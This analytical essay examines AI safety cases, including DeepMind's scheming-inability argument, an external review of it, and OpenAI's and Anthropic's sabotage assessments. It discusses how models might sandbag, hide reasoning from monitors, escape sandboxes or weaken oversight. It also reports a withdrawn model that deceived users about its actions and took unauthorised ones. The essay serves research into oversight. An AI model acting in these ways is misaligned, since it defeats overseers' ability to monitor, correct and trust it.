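| Attackers may have better training data than the evaluators | The evidence from fine-tuning (extra training on the tasks) | Conservative thresholds |
| A scheming model may suddenly become able to resist fine-tuning | The claim that the model didn't sandbag | Watch for abrupt jumps in capability between models |

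In eliminative argumentation, the branches for the first two doubts would end in "undeveloped". Goemans and colleagues say a full case would have to explain how the developer deals with these doubts.

Conservative thresholds are a reasonable answer only if the developer knows roughly how much room to leave. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the tasks and the model solves 15%. If better tools and training data could double the model's score to 30%, the claim would still hold, but if they could triple it to 45%, the claim would be false. The developer therefore needs evidence about how much such improvements usually help, and it won't get that evidence from an attacker who has a secret database of vulnerabilities.

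Some of the template's background assumptions are out of date. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and described autonomous attacks by AI systems as speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* attributes the incident to misaligned agents. Every scenario in the template starts with a human attacker whom the model assists. A developer using the template today would need to add scenarios in which the model is the attacker, and may no longer be able to argue inability at all for its strongest models.

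### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied an inability argument to scheming in real models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that a model needs two abilities to scheme successfully: stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get round it, and situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings to get something done. They built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and did not find a worrying level of either in the models they tested. They concluded that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

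If scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them. Arguing both branches provides a margin of safety, but the margin shrinks if the two abilities tend to develop together. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts were independent, the chance that the model has both abilities would be 1%. But the same improvements in general reasoning would probably help with both, so the chance could be as high as 10%, in which case the second branch would add almost nothing.

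Sandbagging is also an awkward defeater for this argument because a model would need to recognise the test and hide what it was doing to underperform convincingly, and the tests measure those same abilities. We would therefore expect low scores both from a model that can't scheme and from one that schemes very well. A developer can partly answer this by testing a series of models. If capabilities grow gradually, some model in the series should be able to score well on the tests but not yet be able to hide that ability. Goemans and colleagues also assume gradual growth when they propose watching for abrupt jumps.

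Google has released newer models since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The structure of the argument can carry over to them, but the scores can't, because they are evidence only of what one model couldn't do with the tools available when it was tested.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York accept that safety cases have become prominent in AI companies' policies and in international research agendas, but they criticize the quality of the work. They find significant limitations even in the alignment research that explicitly draws on lessons from established assurance practice.

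The worked case concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the capability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It draws on theoretical sketches that AI safety researchers had already published. The combination is demanding because a model that conceals its aims could also conceal what it knows about pathogens. The developer can't use low scores on a weapons test to resolve doubts about capability until it has dealt with the doubt about deception.

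The cyber template does not meet Feakins and colleagues' standard, which puts eliminating a hazard first, because it starts with tests that companies already run. Goemans and colleagues designed it to make explicit the argument behind those tests. They mention ordinary hazard analysis only as support for the overall list of risks, which is outside the part they develop, and they assume somebody else has decided how much risk is acceptable. A developer who followed the template could discover that a test was weak, but it would not prompt her to ask whether a different design would remove the hazard, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data.

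This criticism is weaker against the argument that a model can't help with an attack. If that is true, there is no hazard left to design out, and the developer mainly needs good tests. Once the model can help, the developer has to choose between safeguards, and the usual engineering questions about which hazards to remove and who is responsible for the rest become much more important.

### Whether the person deciding understands the case

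A case can list dozens of defeaters without anyone who relies on it understanding them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this is becoming more likely. Companies are under pressure to release systems quickly, which leaves less time for scrutiny. Writing a good safety case also used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent without reflecting any person's understanding.

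They propose two extra documents, based on Assurance 2.0. One, the Understanding Basis, explains why the safety argument is an adequate basis for understanding the system. It has to show that the argument is coherent, rests on fact, and either agrees with outside knowledge or differs for a stated reason. It also has to identify the argument's "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that aren't strictly true, and show that each is true enough for the decision. For example, a hospital might treat its two generators as identical. That is harmless when working out how much fuel to order, but not when predicting which will fail first if one is thirty years older.

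The other document, the Personal Understanding Statement, is about the person who decides. In it, she claims that she understands enough to make this particular decision. She supports the claim by showing that she can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues also treat unease as a way of finding defeaters. If a manager feels that something is wrong but can't say what it is, she should investigate the feeling, much as a breaker can start with a vague objection and make it precise later.

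To try this out, they invented RobotCorp, a company that makes robots to work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a frontier AI coding agent to write code for its products, and they consider the danger that the agent might scheme, for instance by hiding a fault in the code. They used Google DeepMind's case as a component of a larger one, which includes a table of defeaters sorted by target, status and severity. Several of the defeaters remain open.

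Some of the most useful doubts concern the claim that RobotCorp could take the system down if something went wrong. Barrett and colleagues raise three problems with timing:

- Time may pass between detecting a problem and responding to it.
- AI capabilities may grow during the period that the claim is supposed to cover.
- The agent's code may already be in products that RobotCorp has shipped.

The first of these resembles a doubt in the cyber template, that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond. The third is harder to notice without a particular company in mind. Switching off the agent wouldn't remove a hidden fault from a robot that is lifting crates beside someone in a warehouse. RobotCorp would also need a way to recall or update every robot, and a record of which code the agent wrote.

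The trial changed the decision, the system and the safety argument, and the researchers withdrew a justification for oversight that they had inherited. These changes are a better sign than a long list of refuted doubts with no repairs. But the company is fictional, the people who designed the method also tried it out, and nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding. Barrett and colleagues also point out a practical obstacle, which is that frontier developers don't currently make safety cases for their models available. Customers like RobotCorp would benefit from having one to use as part of their own safety case.

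### What OpenAI asks for

In late September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for training frontier models. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not the model's later use. Under the guidelines, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should submit a structured safety case before such a training run. Several senior managers, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should then review it, and any of them should be able to veto the run.

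The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the main headings of the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. None mentions defeaters, but "Dissents (pre-mortems)" and "Residual risk completeness" come close. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and explain how it happened, which is a good way to find doubts. The explanations become defeaters only if somebody attaches each one to a claim and records how the team settled it. Otherwise a manager could hear a serious objection in a meeting and approve the run anyway without recording why.

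Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement, but wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about "the enumeration pattern", which seems to be the familiar objection that a list of dangers may leave out the one that matters. He also wants attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even if the developer stopped it. In a safety case, if a model tries and fails to escape from its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, the failure supports the claim that the sandbox works, but the attempt is a rebutting defeater of the claim that the model is aligned. A developer that recorded only successful escapes would miss this evidence against alignment.

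By 18 November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, previously only an aspiration, and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The opening of the post describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release, but doesn't mention defeaters. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and restricted access because it can't yet fully rely on alignment, so at that stage it is making a control argument. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. As with any red team, their failures are weak evidence that the sandbox is secure if they are less capable than the model it has to hold.

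OpenAI has also arranged for outsiders to examine some of its claims. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November for assessments that would complement its safety cases. Apollo Research will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not lead models to attempt subversion.
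3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Writing these claims as a safety case would show how much depends on the fourth. Evidence for the third presumably includes monitoring records with no sign of subversion, but those records are much weaker evidence if a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning. The same doubt affects the second claim, because a model might decide to behave well in a test without revealing why. A team with limited time should therefore start with the fourth claim.

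On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed industry-wide standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI proposed measuring capability by perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other tests.

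Such a demonstration would amount to a safety case, and it would need to list defeaters for the threshold itself. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable by improving its reasoning without its perplexity crossing the threshold. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

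### False assurance, immature science and launch dates

A safety case can make a model look safer than it is. An adequate case is hard to write and review, and readers may mistake length for care. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspects that writing safety cases would also harm researchers' judgement, because their job would be to argue that a model is safe. Leveson has made a similar criticism of safety cases in older industries.

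Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the misuse safety case, has had the opposite experience. He expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, and says that working on them drew his attention to problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a service with ten million conversations a day would have about a hundred dangerous ones. Clymer and Greenblatt could both be right, because someone whose job is to find defeaters is more likely to think of the rare problem than someone whose job is to show that the model passed.

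The science is also immature. Researchers have no agreed standard for an adequate case, and Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge". They argue that even imperfect cases make reasoning more rigorous and reveal where people disagree. Those benefits justify writing a case, but not approving a model because of it. If half the branches end in "undeveloped", the case is useful because it shows that the developer doesn't yet have an argument that the model is safe. Clymer doesn't expect companies to be able to give high assurance about dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years.

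The most serious objection is that companies may proceed even when their safety case is weak. Greenblatt thinks companies that couldn't make a strong case would be unlikely to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI's recent decisions are some evidence against this. It paused training of its most capable models in September, even though this weakened its competitive position. It also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes took actions users hadn't authorised.

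Those decisions show that bad results can stop a launch, but they don't show that a safety case was decisive. Mowshowitz reports that Altman described dropping the model as part of the normal course of business, because it wouldn't have been good for users. Dropping it served both safety and commercial interests. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted but whose safety case still had a serious open defeater.

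Greenblatt and Clymer both prefer risk reports for now. In a risk report, a company describes the dangers it has found without having to show that the model is safe. Much of the content could be the same, since a list of open defeaters is also a list of known risks. But an open doubt blocks the top claim of a safety case, whereas a company can publish a risk report full of open doubts and still launch the model. A developer that wants its safety case to be taken seriously could decide before testing which defeaters would stop the launch if it failed to refute them, and publish that list before it knows the results.

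## Reviewing a developer's safety case from outside

A developer that lists its own defeaters may miss some or prefer not to mention them, and an outside reviewer can add these. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe trying this on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, because it lacks the necessary stealth or situational awareness.

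Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong, who led the original work, clarified the intent of the top claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers relied on what DeepMind had published.

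They worked in this order:

1. Each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's first impression influenced the others.
2. They checked the scope: which decision the case supports, what counts as severe harm, where the model will run and how long the argument stays valid.
3. They drew up a model of the whole system, because DeepMind hadn't published one, and sketched ways in which the system could cause harm.
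4. Two members went through every claim and step looking for defeaters. Each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work.
5. They weighed the evidence and looked for counterexamples to the theory behind the argument.
6. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

The first step was surprisingly productive. The members' pooled notes contained many of the problems they later worked out in detail, and the members could already tell that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more problems. The notes also contained doubts that nobody had time to develop, such as the possibility that a model's ability to scheme is a matter of degree. A developer with only a week to spare could probably get much of the benefit by asking several experienced people to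 read its case separately. The later steps added precision by attaching each doubt to a particular claim, and they often produced a suggested repair.

### A top claim wider than its argument

The top claim in Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues' *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* is that an "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the supporting argument covers only scheming. A misaligned model might also do harm openly, for instance by pursuing a slightly wrong goal it learned in training. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately because it expected ordinary oversight to stop any harm that wasn't covert. But the claim then depends heavily on oversight, for which the case offers very little evidence.

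The claim also leaves several terms undefined. DeepMind doesn't specify what counts as "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It is also unclear whether "internal deployment" means deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The scope matters because a model that can edit code for a research experiment has far fewer ways to cause a disaster than one that can edit an Android update.

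The reviewers couldn't establish what the case was for. DeepMind cited it in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, a public summary of the model and its testing, but the reviewers found no clear evidence that anyone had used it to decide whether to deploy the model. They came up with 14 possible purposes, from supporting that decision to heading off regulation. Phuong and colleagues call their argument a "safety case template", which suggests they meant it at least partly as an illustration.

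The period of validity is also a problem. DeepMind applies the result to the tested model and its immediate successors. The model is supposed to be safe because it lacks situational awareness and planning abilities. But these make an AI agent more useful, so DeepMind is working to improve some of them. The reviewers want DeepMind to state in advance what behaviour would show that the argument no longer holds.

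The reviewers' model of the system has 11 components, including memory, tools, access permissions, monitors and the people who approve the work. They say DeepMind's tests cover only one of these, the language model. That is a little unfair, since the situational awareness tests run the model as an agent with tools on a simulated Linux computer. Still, an agent that Google's engineers use every day might have better tools, a longer memory and much more information about the company than the tested one.

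### Twenty defeaters, half of them new

The published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind's defeater about sandbagging appears twice, once for each set of tests, so only 19 are distinct. The reviewers' numbering also skips two labels, so they may have dropped or merged two defeaters before publication. Five of the defeaters show the range. The classification by kind is an interpretation, because the reviewers don't sort them this way.

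| Doubt | Who raised it | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument covers only scheming, but the top claim covers all severe harm | Reviewers | Undercutting | Narrow the claim, or add an argument for each other route to harm |
| Nobody has shown that the oversight works | Reviewers | Undermining | Have people or models attempt sabotage under the real oversight, and count how often it succeeds |
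| One of the two abilities may be enough, because the setting can supply the other | Reviewers | Rebutting | Show that the model lacks both, using the tools and information it will really have |
| The situational awareness tests are too narrow | Reviewers | Undercutting | Add tests that involve memory, longer prompts and several sessions |
| The human comparison groups are too small | DeepMind | Undermining | Test more people |

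The doubt about oversight is probably the most important. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight, such as code review and security monitoring, has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a misaligned model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled human. DeepMind's researchers cite threat modelling and examples in their diagram as evidence for the premise about employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it.

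They then tried to rebut the premise with two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases one bad change got past ordinary controls without stealth.

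Knight Capital's loss doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because it was less than half their $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike outage does, and it refutes the premise that "humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm" if the premise is taken literally. But DeepMind was writing about sabotage, and the outage was an accident. It shows that a disastrous change can slip through, but not how often a saboteur could rely on that. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, which may be a better example because the French bank lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after one of its traders deliberately hid his positions, although people could argue about how exceptional his stealth was.

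The third doubt concerns DeepMind's claim that it only has to show the model lacks one of the two abilities. The reviewers reply that a stealthy model's prompt may contain the relevant facts, so the model doesn't have to discover them. A model with good awareness but little stealth might also persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability can be enough, the developer has to show that the model lacks both.

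DeepMind's safety case holds if the model passes fewer than 80% of the stealth tests or fewer than 80% of the awareness tests. A future model could therefore pass all five stealth tests and eight of the eleven awareness tests (73%) and still count as safe. Replacing "or" with "and" would close this gap, and current models would still count as safe, because DeepMind reports that they passed only two of the stealth tests and three of the awareness tests. The change wouldn't fully answer the doubt, though, because a low score on the awareness tests isn't very reassuring if a prompt can supply the awareness that a model lacks.

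Those awareness tests also mostly measure a single skill. In nine of the eleven, the model has to recognize that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. For example, a setting might limit the length of its answers when the task needs a long one. The other two tests involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in a log. A model that never tries to edit its settings can pass at most two tests, even if its situational awareness is otherwise strong. One that learns to edit them could pass nine, the number at which DeepMind would stop relying on this branch.

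The doubt about human comparison groups is easier to settle. DeepMind defines "top human-level" stealth as the 95th percentile of human ability, but only five people attempted some of the tests. That is too few to estimate the 95th percentile, so DeepMind compared the models with the better half of each group instead. This is probably cautious, because a lower threshold makes it easier for a model to count as stealthy. Recruiting more people would still be worthwhile, since one unusually good participant in such a small group could raise the threshold considerably.

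### How strongly the test results count

The reviewers graded the evidence with a confirmation measure, expressed in words rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlap. For both abilities, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the broader claim the safety case needs, that the model lacks the ability that would matter in real use.

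They considered some stealth tests more informative than others. In one of the most informative, the model works as a personal assistant and must secretly make its user miss a meeting, then remove the evidence. No model succeeded in 50 attempts. This is useful evidence because a stealthy model should do better at a task that combines several kinds of concealment.

In another test, the model advises a person choosing between two job applicants and secretly favours the worse one. People without an assistant almost always chose the better applicant, but those advised by a sabotaging model chose the worse one 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers consider this weak evidence about stealth, since the model may have succeeded because it was persuasive or quick. Phuong and colleagues found some evidence that speed helped. When they slowed one model's replies, the rate of successful sabotage that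 raised no suspicion fell by eight percentage points. Whichever ability was responsible, the company would still have hired the wrong person, so the result is better evidence of how easily people can be misled under ordinary conditions, a premise DeepMind left almost without evidence.

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it from new angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". Other reviewers might reasonably skip the grades if time is short, as long as they still ask how a capable model could have produced the same results.

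### Counter-cases and risk cases

A list of defeaters can leave a reader unsure whether the problems invalidate the safety case or are only minor flaws. The reviewers wrote their counter-cases to combine related doubts into arguments that DeepMind would have to answer as a whole.

The reviewers' first argument is that the test results can't justify the conclusion. They give six objections in support, and hold that any one would be enough if it were strong. One is that the tests record only what a model does, so they can't distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that understands and chooses not to act. Another is that testing a black box can't establish the very low failure rates that critical systems need. This last objection would defeat nearly any safety case for a current AI model. It is a good reason to demand other kinds of evidence, but it isn't specific to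 DeepMind's tests.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. AI agents can work faster than employees and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of a model may share the same flaw. The people checking their work get tired, come to trust the system too much and may believe its explanations. DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these differences. The reviewers add that a model might help write the software that later monitors it or its successors, in which case the monitoring isn't an independent safeguard.

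The third is that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the company that makes it. Test results don't show whether the company controls changes between versions, protects its testing software from tampering, employs competent safety staff or would resist commercial pressure to weaken its safeguards. Phuong and colleagues could fairly answer that a research paper about tests isn't the place to prove this, but somebody would still have to prove it before relying on the tests to deploy a dangerous model.

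None of the counter-cases is an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes the more ambitious step of having opponents write a "risk case", an argument that the system does pose an unacceptable risk, for a regulator to consider alongside the developer's safety case. The arrangement resembles a trial, with an advocate on each side.

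A risk case gives someone a reason to search for harms that the safety case never mentions, whereas a counter-case can succeed by finding one bad inference. But a risk case is much harder to write, especially for an outsider who can't test the model. A regulator would also have to decide in advance what happens if neither side is convincing. If opponents had to prove danger before the regulator could block a model, a developer could win by withholding information. It would be safer to keep the burden of proof on the developer and treat a failed risk case as evidence of safety only to the extent that its writers had a real chance of finding the danger.

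### How much weight the review deserves

Barrett and colleagues completed only one round. They don't report what DeepMind thought of their draft, and the company doesn't seem to have published a reply. Some of their objections may have simple answers. For instance, DeepMind might have a detailed description of its internal oversight that it didn't want to publish. A second round would have separated gaps in the company's safety work from gaps in the paper.

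The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They acknowledge this and praise DeepMind for setting out its reasoning and some of its own defeaters. They worry that public criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases. The worry is reasonable, because a detailed published argument gives critics far more material than a short assurance that the model is safe.

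Another limitation is that Robin Bloomfield, one of the authors, helped to create Assurance 2.0, the method the team used. Some of the findings are departures from the form that method recommends. For example, DeepMind attached evidence directly to a claim without a step explaining the connection. A missing step can hide a bad inference, but a reviewer trained in a different method might not have counted it as a fault. The authors also judged the value of their own review, and had no review by a second team working without the method to compare it with.

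Some evidence suggests that their doubts are useful in practice. In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues withdrew a justification for oversight that came from DeepMind's case, and they developed a separate argument about how RobotCorp would oversee the agent's code. The review will have affected a real system only if DeepMind itself makes a comparable change.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

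METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of such actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with an internal and an external review.

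Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. Seeing both drafts lets a reviewer tell readers of the public version whether a deleted passage affects the conclusion. Those readers can't otherwise tell whether the passage contains a harmless technical detail or a serious problem.

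Anthropic revised the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, during the review, giving METR one version on 11 February 2026 and another on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the report contains adequate information and rigorous analysis. METR thought the March version generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve it in places. It published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how they differ, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March text.

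In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a different argument, that there is very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR again published an original and an updated review, and promised another if Anthropic's public changes materially affected METR's opinions. It recommends that readers start with the original review, because that one describes the report as METR first received it.

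Publishing reviews of both the draft and the final version of a developer's report is good practice. If the developer fixes its report before publication and the reviewer discusses only the final version, readers may think the reviewer found little wrong. Publishing both reviews records the doubts and the repairs, much as a team can keep old defeaters visible in its safety case. It also lets readers check whether the developer changed its evidence or only its wording.

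The DeepMind reviewers were free to choose their own questions and objections but had to guess at much of the system. METR could read confidential material but depended on Anthropic to supply it. A developer can also attach conditions to access, as OpenAI did when it required its own staff to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Independence, access and time

A review is independent only if the developer cannot choose its findings. The reviewers should be able to publish a negative verdict without the developer's approval, although the developer can reasonably ask them to remove secrets. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that reviewers try to show that the system is not safe, to balance the bias of the people who wrote the case. They would like the safety case to list the company as its author rather than named employees. The company is responsible for the decision, and people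 find it easier to criticise an organisation's work than a colleague's.

The access a reviewer needs depends on the claim. The written argument may be enough to check the logic. To check a claim about oversight, reviewers need to know who approves the model's actions, how quickly those people can stop it and what the monitors have missed. Barrett and colleagues ask for at least a description of the system, sample logs, monitor outputs and examples of failures or near misses. Ideally, reviewers could also run the tests themselves and change the prompts. When a developer has to keep evidence confidential, Barrett and colleagues want the developer to state publicly that the evidence exists and what role it plays, and to show it to trusted reviewers.

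Time may be the hardest of the three to get. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has proposed that companies voluntarily share frontier models with a standards body for up to 30 days before release. The DeepMind review took four person-months, so finishing it in 30 days would require four people working full time and leave no time for the developer to reply. A developer could avoid the rush by sharing its argument before the model is finished. Reviewers could then reject an unclear top claim in the first week and spend the final month on test results. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they might have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information.

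The law guarantees little of this so far. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which the DeepMind reviewers consulted when defining severe harm, doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The existing reviews have depended mostly on companies' willingness. DeepMind chose to publish its case, and Anthropic described its pilot report as practice for obligations its own policy might later impose. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 go further in one respect by naming specific claims for outsiders to assess. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and has the strongest motive to do so when reviewers are about to find something serious.
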